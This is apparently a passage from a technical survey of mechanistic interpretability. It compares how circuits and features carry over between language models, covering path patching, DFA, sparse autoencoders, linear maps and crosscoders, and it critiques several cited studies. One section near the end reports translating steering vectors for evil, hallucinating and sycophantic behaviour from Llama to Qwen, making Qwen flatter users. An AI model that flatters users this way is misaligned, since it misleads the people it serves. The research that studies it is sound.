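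Each step can have a high share of the effect without the whole chain explaining the behaviour. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to test complete sets of paths. They give every path outside the hypothesis a counterfactual input and measure how much of the behaviour survives. In a two-layer model, they tested the standard account of induction heads, in which the key comes from a previous token head, and the query and value come directly from the tokens. The separate hypotheses about the value, query and key explained 64%, 49% and 53% of the effect, but together they explained only 28%. Adding paths through first-layer heads raised this to 49%. The same test on Pythia would keep all three steps of the IOI circuit and give every other path a counterfactual input.

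Tigges and colleagues' three steps also do not test the connection from previous token heads to the induction heads' keys. Testing it in Pythia 1B could help explain why removing previous token heads did so much more damage there than removing induction heads.

Separate work supports the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers in Pythia. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied the inhibition mechanism in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and found that heads communicate through only a few directions in the residual stream. They looked for these directions in the weights, using a score for how strongly one head's output matrix lines up with a later head's input matrix:

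score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

For this connection, W₁ is the S-inhibition head's value-output product and W₂ is the name mover's query-key product. With whole matrices, the score didn't reliably separate connected heads from random ones. Splitting each sender's matrix into simple components made the score work much better. One component of head 8.6 in GPT-2 small scored five standard deviations above the average component for its connection to head 9.9. Removing the top component from a single S-inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's preference for "Mary" by 7% to 14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. A weight score can suggest which connections to test, but it doesn't show that the model uses them on a given prompt.

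#### Changing heads and larger circuits

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. A researcher who looked for the same head at a later checkpoint would wrongly conclude that the circuit had disappeared.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits because more heads took on the same role. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was 0.72 for IOI and ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across four tasks. If these correlations were computed from the six Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B, only the correlation of 0.90 for the greater-than task is statistically significant at the 5% level. The trend is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it for IOI.

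### Copy suppression hurts GPT-2 small and helps Pythia

Copy suppression heads attend to an earlier word that the model is already likely to predict and lower its logit. In GPT-2 small, these are the negative name movers, which work against the right answer by lowering the logit of "Mary". Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in Pythia lower the logit of "John" instead, which helps the model answer correctly.

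They suggest that the heads do the same thing in both models but receive different inputs. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the information reaches these heads, and the heads then suppress the name that occurs more often. They also found that Pythia's name movers use the S-inhibition heads' signal but its copy suppression heads don't.

The hypothesis that these heads lower the logit of a name the model already predicts holds in both models, but the hypothesis that they work against the right answer fails in Pythia. It also fails in GPT-2 medium, where head 19.1 helps in the same way, so the reversal isn't simply a difference between the GPT-2 and Pythia families.

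### Comparing numbers in six models

The number-comparison study by Bhardia and colleagues also looked for matching heads and connections in six models, all of which chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" on at least 98% of the questions. The researchers ran activation patching on all six, plotted the heads' outputs and inputs along their two main directions of variation, and tried to steer the answer by adding one of these directions to a head's output. They ran path patching only on the four Qwen models.

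The table gives the share of the logit gap that each patch restored. The researchers patched heads at the final position, so differences in how tokenizers group digits don't affect which word they patched.

| Model | Top head | Next head | Strongest listed connection into the top head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | 20.12 → 24.5 (0.15) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | 15.9 → 17.1 (0.25) |
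| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | None listed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | 0.3 → 18.15 (0.04) |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | Not tested |

The clearest match is between the two smallest models. In each, one earlier head feeds the two heads that matter most for the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 feeds 24.5 and 24.7, with effects of 0.149 and 0.104 (the paper's main text gives 0.14 and 0.10). In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 feeds 17.1 and 17.11, with effects of 0.25 and 0.15.

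In Qwen2.5-3B, the two receivers affect different neurons. Head 24.5 contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 contributes most to one that promotes "No". Bhardia and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut split in Qwen3-1.7B.

The researchers conclude that this branching structure is consistent across all the Qwen models, but their path patching results don't support that for the two larger ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest sender to the top head is in the first layer and has an effect of only 0.04. In Qwen3-4B, the reported connections to and from head 22.6 have effects of 0.02 or less. But the most important head in that model was 22.5, and 22.6 wasn't among the top ten. Either the label is wrong or the researchers tested the wrong head, so we can learn little from the weak connections.

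The study also doesn't specify whether it patched the receivers' queries, keys or values. This matters in Qwen2.5-3B, where heads 24.5 and 24.7 share one set of keys and values. If head 20.12 acts through these, its connections to the two heads are a single change that reaches both. This wouldn't apply in Qwen3-1.7B, where heads 17.1 and 17.11 have separate keys and values.

#### An earlier signal in Llama and Gemma

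In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts separated clearly only after the layer with the top head, 61% to 67% of the way through the model. In Llama 3 8B, they were already separate by layer 13, and in Gemma 2 9B they began to separate around layer 18, both just over 40% of the way through. The top heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to pass on or amplify a signal that already exists.

Bhardia and colleagues left Llama and Gemma out of path patching because no small group of heads stood out as receivers. That is true of Gemma, whose top two heads have nearly equal effects. But Llama's top head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. Path patching also doesn't need a dominant head as a starting point, because the logits can serve as the first receiver, as they did in GPT-2 small. The method could find the heads that produce the early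 signal, which is a good reason to run it.

The study provides evidence that the answer emerges earlier in Llama and Gemma, and that the work is more spread out in Gemma. It doesn't show that their heads are connected differently from Qwen's, because nobody tested those connections. The Llama and Gemma models were also instruction-tuned, while the paper doesn't label the Qwen models that way, so some of the difference could come from later training.

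### When many heads share the sender's role

Patching one head at a time can miss a connection that is spread across many heads. In the earlier calculation, one S-inhibition head lowered the score for "John" by 2. Suppose that eight heads in the target model each lower it by 0.25 instead. Patching one of them reduces the name mover's attention to "Mary" only from 0.88 to 0.85, and its preference for "Mary" over "John" by less than 8%. Patching all eight together removes the preference. The eight separate effects add up to only about 61%, because attention isn't linear in the scores.

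Testing one sender at a time with a 10% cutoff would find nothing, even though the role and its connection were both present. The test should therefore also patch all candidates together, and then all earlier heads together.

| All earlier heads together | Heads one at a time | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | A few large effects | A small group of heads steers the receiver |
| Large effect | Only small effects | Many heads share the job, or some can replace others |
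| No effect | No effect | The receiver doesn't depend on earlier heads through this input |

The last row is the best evidence that a connection is missing, provided the researcher uses a counterfactual that changes the information the connection carries and measures the name movers' attention as well as the logit difference. Backup heads can restore the logit difference after a patch, but they come too late in the model to restore the name movers' attention.

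If many heads share the job, the researcher can add senders in order of their individual effects and measure how the combined effect grows. A fixed cutoff can leave out heads that the circuit needs. In Gemma-2-2B, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* first selected 33 heads for one of its circuits, stopping where the ranked effects levelled off. That circuit wasn't faithful enough, so the researchers added heads until it reached 90% of the model's accuracy, which took 41 heads in total.

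Large sets of senders also need a control, because random heads may influence the same receiver. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how cues such as a suggested answer change a model's choice. The researchers proposed that three "reader" heads pick up the cue and pass it to later "writer" heads. Patching the three readers reversed 17 of 76 changed answers, but patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. With the writers held fixed, the random heads reversed only three answers, so most of their effect also went through the writers, and that path wasn't specific to the proposed readers. For IOI, the equivalent control would patch random heads from the S-inhibition heads' layers into the name movers' queries. If they had nearly as much effect as the candidates, the experiment would show that the name movers depend on earlier heads, but not which ones do the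 S-inhibition heads' job.

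## Predicting the target circuit from the source circuit

Path patching and automated circuit discovery both search the target model from scratch. A researcher who has the source circuit could instead use it to predict which parts of the target model matter, and then test the prediction. In April 2026, Shao and colleagues introduced Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), which learns to make such predictions.

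### How DFA works

DFA starts from an importance score for every head and MLP block in the source model, which a gradient-based attribution method supplies. These scores form a row of numbers, s. Multiplying s by a learned matrix W gives a predicted score for every part of the target model:

ŝ = sW

W has a row for each source part and a column for each target part. Between Llama-3 1B, with 528 parts, and Llama-3 3B, with 700, it has 369,600 entries. A sigmoid function then turns each predicted score into a mask value between 0 and 1:

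m_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŝ_j))

The table works through an invented case with two source heads, A and B, and three target heads, X, Y and Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of W for A (source score 2) | 1.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Row of W for B (source score 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Predicted score | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Mask value | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The mask sets how much of each part's original activity survives:

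new output of part j = m_j × (output on the original prompt) + (1 − m_j) × (output on the counterfactual)

If X and Z both output 8 on the original prompt and 4 on the counterfactual, X now outputs 7.8 and Z outputs 4.2. Training adjusts W to minimise

loss = KL(P_original ‖ P_masked) + λ × (average of all m_j)

The first term, the KL divergence, is small when the masked model makes the same predictions as the intact one. The second term is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, W could set every mask value close to 1 and keep the whole model.

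Training doesn't need a known circuit for the target model, but it needs many runs of that model on both prompts. DFA therefore saves computation only if a researcher reuses the same W for further tasks.

### Results from Llama 1B to Llama 3B

Shao and colleagues used the six tasks in the MIB benchmark: IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, addition, subtraction, and easy and hard science questions. They trained W on the task being predicted, on a closely related task, or on all five other tasks. They ranked the target's parts by predicted score and judged the ranking by its circuit performance ratio (CPR), the area under its faithfulness curve.

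A useless ranking still gets a CPR of about 0.25. In the procedure from Mueller and colleagues, the two largest circuits contain 50% and 100% of the model. If faithfulness is 0 up to 50% and 1 for the full model, the area under the straight line between those points is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

The table gives the CPR for each task, and its last four rows are controls. "Scrambled scores" shuffles the source scores before applying the trained W, and "permuted W" shuffles the trained matrix's columns. The depth-only map is untrained and links each source layer to the two target layers nearest in relative depth.

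| | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution on the target | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DFA, trained on the same task | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| DFA, trained on a related task | – | – | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DFA, trained on the other five | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
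| Random W | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Scrambled scores | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Permuted W | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Depth-only map | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For every task, DFA beat every control when W was trained on the other five. This is the best evidence that the source scores and the learned map both contribute to the prediction.

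DFA also matched or beat direct attribution on four of the six tasks, but on three of those four, direct attribution was barely better than random (0.28 for IOI, 0.26 for addition and 0.25 for subtraction). Shao and colleagues label direct attribution an upper bound, although much better methods exist. When Mueller and colleagues tested IOI on Llama-3.1 8B, the faithfulness of circuits built from whole nodes differed from a perfect 1 by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.01 for circuits built from edges.

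Training W on the same task gives little evidence about transfer. For any fixed set of source scores that aren't all zero, some W maps them to any given set of target scores, so training can find a good mask for the target without learning anything from the source circuit. Such training is close to the mask-learning methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, which use only one model.

The "other five" row is a better test, but every held-out task except IOI has a close relative among the other five. The training set for addition includes subtraction, the training set for easy science questions includes the hard ones, and multiple choice shares its format with both science tasks. On IOI, DFA scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 for scrambled scores.

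### Recovery with the random baseline subtracted

To compare model pairs, Shao and colleagues divide DFA's CPR by that of direct attribution. This ratio gives credit for the 0.25 that a useless ranking earns. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 8B, for example, a random W would "recover" 0.25/1.02, or 25%. Subtracting the random baseline from both figures corrects this:

recovery = (DFA − random) / (direct − random)

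The table shows the multiple-choice results with the correction applied. For DFA, it uses the better of the same-task and held-out scores, as Shao and colleagues do.

| Source → target | DFA | Direct | Random W | Reported recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 45% | 27% |
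| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 29% | 6% |

Although Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap in size grows, DFA's score hardly changed between the 3B and 8B Llama targets (0.48 and 0.51). Recovery fell because direct attribution's score rose from 0.47 to 1.02. Direct attribution also did better on the 8B model than on the 3B for the other five tasks, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that DFA sometimes outperforms it because attribution gets less reliable in larger models.

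In Qwen, even the small corrected figures may be noise. Shao and colleagues tried three attribution methods on each of the three Qwen pairs, and in all nine cases at least one control beat DFA's best multiple-choice score. From Qwen 0.5B to 3B, one method gave 0.36 with the proper source scores and 0.60 with scrambled ones. The test set has only 50 multiple-choice questions, and they report only one value for each control, so the variation between shuffles is unknown. They don't report the depth-only map for Qwen.

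### The IOI circuit under DFA

When training uses the other five tasks, most predictions on IOI are close to random. These figures use the same attribution method as the tables above.

| Source → target | Direct | DFA, trained on the other five | Best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Llama 1B → 8B | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B → 8B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
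| Qwen 0.5B → 3B | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 1.5B → 3B | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 1.42 | 0.25 | 0.25 (random W only) |

Llama 3B to 8B is the exception, with a corrected recovery of 84% and a score twice that of the best control. That test would be worth repeating with more shuffles.

The GPT-2 result is more surprising, because Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick had found all the main components of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium by hand. The training tasks are part of the problem. GPT-2 small gets 10% or less on each of the other five, so its scores on them come from a model that is mostly failing. But training W on IOI itself gave only 0.22. A ranking with a CPR of 1.42 exists, and some W would produce it from GPT-2 small's scores, so the training failed to find it. It may have failed because training rewards soft masks that preserve the probabilities of all tokens, while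 the CPR depends only on which parts rank highest and on the logit difference. A poor DFA score is therefore not evidence that the target model lacks the circuit.

### What W can learn from other tasks

The form of the method limits what it can predict for a new task. If W trains by plain gradient descent, each step adds a multiple of the source scores for one of the training tasks. The prediction for a new task is then

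ŝ_new = s_new W₀ + sum over training tasks t of (s_new · s_t) g_t

where W₀ is the matrix before training, s_t holds the source scores for task t, and g_t is the pattern of target scores that training built up for that task. The prediction is a blend of the training tasks' patterns, with more weight on tasks whose source circuits resemble the new one. (Other optimisers change the details.) If the target model had a name mover that none of the other five tasks used, DFA would have little chance of giving it a high score.

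DFA could also succeed by learning a list of parts that the model uses for most tasks, since circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model overlap heavily. Shao and colleagues found that a W trained on one task often works about as well on others, which fits this explanation. Scrambling the scores can't rule it out because that destroys the pattern shared across tasks along with the task-specific one. A better control would give W the source scores for a different task. If the scores for addition predicted Llama's IOI circuit as well as the scores for IOI did, W would have learned nothing specific to IOI.

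Replacing W with a small neural network raised the average CPR from 0.38 to 0.50 when training and testing used the same task, but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out tasks. Shao and colleagues also trained a linear map to reproduce the target's attribution scores directly. Its CPR averaged only 0.31 on held-out tasks, perhaps because the scores it was trained to reproduce were close to useless on three of the six tasks.

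### What a port between families would need

In every pair that Shao and colleagues report, both models belong to the same family. The appendix adds three GPT-2 pairs and a reverse test from Llama 3B to 1B. It mentions weaker transfer across "cross-family gaps", but none of its tables includes a cross-family pair, and the weak Qwen results come from mapping one Qwen model to another.

A W from GPT-2 to Llama is mathematically possible. The two models don't need matching token positions, because each part gets one score for the whole prompt. The harder requirement is a varied set of tasks that both models can do. The MIB tasks won't work for GPT-2 small, so a researcher would need simpler ones, such as continuing sequences and subject–verb agreement. Tokenizers further limit the choice of tasks. For example, Mueller and colleagues left Gemma and Qwen out of their arithmetic tests because these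 models split numbers into digits.

A fair test would hold out IOI and everything similar to it, use many shuffles for each control, and include the wrong-task control. It would also compare DFA with a mask trained directly on the target for the same amount of time. Even a successful prediction would only list important parts, so the researcher would still need attention signatures and path patching to tell whether a highly ranked head is a name mover or an S-inhibition head.

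There may also be less to transfer between families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* predicts that a circuit from Llama 3 70B won't transfer to Mistral Large if the differences it found between 1B models persist at larger scales. DFA could test this, though a failure would be hard to interpret given the GPT-2 result.

Other designs avoid learning a separate W for each pair of models. *Circuit Distillation* (2025), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's circuit, pairs heads whose removal has the most similar effect on performance. This is simple, but removing a name mover can do as much damage as removing an S-inhibition head, so similar effects don't show that two heads have the same role. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Lampert and colleagues, 2026) trains one graph neural network on circuits from several combinations of model and task. *From Circuit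 Evidence to Mechanistic Theory* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) learns logical rules that describe a circuit's structure independently of the model's size, and reports that these rules support transfer between architecture families. Such rules are closer to a circuit hypothesis than a matrix is, because a person can read them and say what would refute them.

### Universal Circuits in vision models

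A researcher can train a set of features that both models share, instead of mapping one model's parts to the other's. Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues did this for pairs of large vision models in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) and called the result Universal Circuits.

Universal Circuits extend the cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces a model's MLP blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads from one layer and can help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones (*CLT-Forge*, 2026). The extension shares these features between two models as well as across layers. Training rewards sparse features and faithful outputs.

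The researchers then found the circuit for each image class, such as "rabbit", in both models and kept the features that appeared in both circuits. A few hundred shared features per pair gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Both models also had hundreds of other features that only one model's circuit used. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to another without any gradient steps in the receiving model, which is stronger evidence than overlap alone that the correspondence is usable.

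Thasarathan and colleagues haven't shown that Universal Circuits work for language models. The closest language-model work, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), trains shared features for models with different architectures and treats them as hypotheses that need separate validation. Different tokenizers would also cause problems, because shared features need matching positions in the two models.

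IOI would be an awkward first test because the circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, while cross-layer transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs. Shared features might represent "John is repeated" in both models, but they wouldn't explain how a name mover head comes to attend to "Mary". A transcoder feature can also write to many later layers at once, so it can reproduce their outputs while skipping the intermediate steps that a port is meant to compare.

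## Translating features between models with linear maps and crosscoders

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads write a signal about the repeated name into the residual stream, and the name mover heads read it. If Pythia-160M uses the same circuit, some direction in its residual stream should carry the same signal. Both residual streams have 768 dimensions, but a vector from GPT-2 small has no particular meaning in Pythia because training gives each model its own coordinates. A researcher has to translate the vector before testing what it does in Pythia.

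Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. For an activation x, it computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder computes a strength for every feature, the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero, and the decoder rebuilds x from the rest. Each feature therefore has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that it adds to the rebuilt activation. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 500 in one model's SAE does not correspond to feature 500 in another's.

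### Matching features by when they are active

The simplest method runs both models on the same text and pairs each source feature with the target feature whose strength rises and falls with it most closely:

match score of source feature i = max over target features j of corr(f_i, g_j)

Here f_i and g_j are the two features' strengths on each token. The researcher doesn't need to know what any feature means, but the two models need the same tokenizer so that the strengths can be compared token by token.

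Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used this method to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba, which has no attention. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues who found the IOI circuit.) The two models share a tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of each model and computed the correlations over a million tokens. They also matched Pythia's features with those of two more closely related models.

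| Pythia-160M's features matched with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Even when both sets of SAEs describe the same model, the average falls 0.19 short of a perfect match. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only 0.02 more. The Mamba drop is slightly understated, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so there are twice as many candidates for each Pythia feature. Most of the mismatch still seems to come from the SAEs.

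The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for broader patterns usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. A feature for the word "John" should therefore be easy to match, but the IOI circuit depends on something more like "this name has occurred before", which is likely to have a weaker match.

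Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether matched features also have a similar geometry. They paired features between models from the same developer, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top tokens had nothing in common, and pairs that shared a partner, which left about 10% to 30% of the pairs. They then measured how well linear transformations could align the two sets of decoder directions for the remaining pairs. The score between middle layers of the two Gemma models was 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.009 for random pairings.

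That result applies only to the features that survived the filters. The sample of text was also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would be active on about two of them, and two unrelated features that each fire once, on the same token, have a correlation of 1. Lan and colleagues found that varying the number of tokens didn't drastically change their overall scores. Translating a specific rare feature, however, takes much more text.

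#### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features (TopK) varied more across seeds than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the total strength of active features.

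The features that differ between SAEs seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. As a group, however, they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across SAEs, and each SAE had divided those subspaces into features differently.

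Failing to find a match in the target model is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature, unless the feature has reappeared in a second SAE trained on the source model. If it doesn't reappear, matching a small group of related features may work better than matching one.

### Carrying a direction through a linear map

A researcher can also fit a map between the two models' activations and send any direction through it, whether or not an SAE found that direction. For activations h_A and h_B on the same text, the maps in both directions are

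h_B ≈ M h_A + b

h_A ≈ N h_B + c

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained M and N together to minimise

loss = ‖M h_A + b − h_B‖² + ‖N h_B + c − h_A‖² + α × (round-trip errors)

The last term measures how far an activation is from its original value after being mapped to the other model and back. Training the maps used activations from 180,000 samples of web text and took about 1% of the computation needed to train an SAE on Pythia-160M. All the model pairs came from one family and shared a tokenizer.

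To test the maps, they ran the early layers of one model, mapped the activations across and finished with the later layers of the other. The table gives the loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
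| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Only the combination that starts in GPT-2 small and ends in GPT-2 medium does about as well as the weaker of its two models. The others do worse than either model alone, so a linear map loses some information even within a family. SAEs carried through the map also get worse. The GPT-2 SAE leaves 11% of the variance unexplained in the small model and 39% in the medium one.

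#### Reading and writing directions translate differently

A steering vector is something a researcher adds to an activation to change the model's behaviour. A probe is a direction that gives an activation a score, for example for whether a name has occurred twice. They need different translations:

steering vector: v_B = M v_A

probe: w_B = Nᵀ w_A

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and model B stores the first at twice its size in model A. The steering vector (1, 1) in A then becomes (2, 1) in B. In A, the probe (1, 1) adds the two coordinates, so it gives the activation (3, 4) a score of 7. That activation becomes (6, 4) in B, where the probe must become (½, 1) to keep scores the same. Translating the probe like the steering vector, to (2, 1), would give a score of 16.

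Neither formula includes the offset b, because a steering vector is a difference between two activations and the offset cancels. Not all papers omit it. For example, *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers steering vectors from small to large models in the same family with a formula that adds the offset to the vector. Every translated vector then contains the same extra component, regardless of its intended effect.

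Chen and colleagues used steering vectors to make Gemma 2 models answer English prompts in another language, and compared each model's own vectors with translated ones. Results varied widely by language. The 2B model's own German vector produced German 81% of the time, and the one translated from the 9B model did so 79% of the time. The 9B model's own Greek vector worked 87% of the time, but the translated one worked only 4% of the time. Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better, so a map may fail on content that was rare in the text used to fit it.

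The target model's own vector isn't always a good baseline either. For French in the 9B model, that vector worked only 9% of the time, compared with 69% for the translated one. The ratio of the two would make the translation look excellent, when the more obvious problem is the poor baseline.

#### Linear maps between families

Chen and colleagues left other model families for future work. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) also used learned maps to transfer activation interventions between language models, with a view to safety applications. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide direct evidence across families, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text and tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment. They read each activation at the last token of a text, which avoids aligning the tokens within it.

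Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance. Translated steering vectors did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, keeping a smaller share of their effect. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance, so the gap is only a tendency.

They also found that, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best one for steering. So a direction translated into Llama could detect repeated names very well without being the one that Llama's name movers respond to.

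### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one dictionary of features for both. Each model has its own encoder E and decoder D:

f = BatchTopK((E_A x_A + E_B x_B) / 2)

x̂_A = D_A f

x̂_B = D_B f

BatchTopK keeps only the strongest feature activations across a batch of text. Training the crosscoder minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors for the two models. Each feature has a decoder direction in each model, and this pair of directions is the feature's translation between the models.

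In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, published in February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. They trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the two models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chats. Its dictionary had 131,072 features, about 200 of them active at a time. Collecting the activations took about a day on three high-end GPUs, and training took another day on one GPU.

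They rescaled the activations so that both models contributed equally. Skipping this step can ruin a comparison between model families. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so without rescaling, errors on Llama would barely affect training.

#### Aligning text that two tokenizers split differently

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations that correspond to the same text. Keeping only words that are single tokens in both models would work for a set of IOI prompts but not for 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead matched windows of text:

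1. Decode the next token in each model and compare the text.
2. If the text is the same, pair the two activations.
3. If it differs, add a token to whichever window has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. Once the windows match, pair the activations at their last tokens and move on.

If one tokenizer splits " Neel" into " Ne" and "el" and another keeps it whole, the procedure pairs the activation at "el", where the name is complete, with the one at " Neel". If one tokenizer splits the year 1989 into "198" and "9" and another splits it into single digits, the procedure pairs "198" with "8" and the final "9" with the final "9". It discards the single-digit model's activations at the first two digits, along with any step of a circuit that happens there.

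The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 test sequences for Llama and Qwen. Seven of the eight failures were chats, and most involved unusual characters such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

#### Sections reserved for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to find differences between models, so they divided the dictionary in advance. They reserved 5% of the features for Llama and 5% for Qwen, and shared the remaining 90% between them. The Llama decoder can't use Qwen's reserved features, and vice versa. This version explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard crosscoder.

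Qwen's reserved section contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. Each strongly changed its own model's answers on 30 prompts and had almost no effect on the other model. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found a GPT-OSS feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. But most of the features in the reserved sections didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the method is better for suggesting differences than for establishing them.

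#### Steering vectors from Llama to Qwen

The shared section is more useful for a port. To test it, Jiralerspong and Bricken took three steering vectors from Llama, for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour, that they had found without the crosscoder. They picked the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector and averaged the same features' Qwen directions:

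v_B = (sum of w_i d_i^B) / (sum of w_i)

The weight w_i is the cosine similarity between the feature's Llama direction and the original vector. They then rescaled the result to the original vector's length. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter users much as the original did in Llama.

Each vector differed substantially from every feature in the dictionary. The highest similarity to any Llama direction was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. If the ten features' directions were at right angles to each other, they could therefore account for at most 68% of the hallucination vector's squared length (10 × 0.26²). A circuit may depend on the missing part even if the model's general behaviour looks right.

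#### The exclusivity score

To check that the reserved features really belonged to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a test that didn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map, as Chen and colleagues had, and sent each feature through it. They steered the source model with the original direction and the target with the translated one, using prompts such as "Tell me something". A language model then rated how similar the effects were, from 1 to 5:

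exclusivity = 6 − similarity

Features from the reserved sections received a score of 5 more often than the most one-sided features from a standard crosscoder did. Shared features scored nearly the same under both methods.

A high score can also mean that the map failed. Chen and colleagues could steer both Gemma 2 models into Greek with each model's own vector, but the vector translated from the 2B model to the 9B model hardly worked. By this score, Greek would look exclusive to the smaller model. The printed formula for the map also adds the offset to each direction, which could make translated features behave less like the originals. This would affect both methods, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

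### Three ways a crosscoder can mislead

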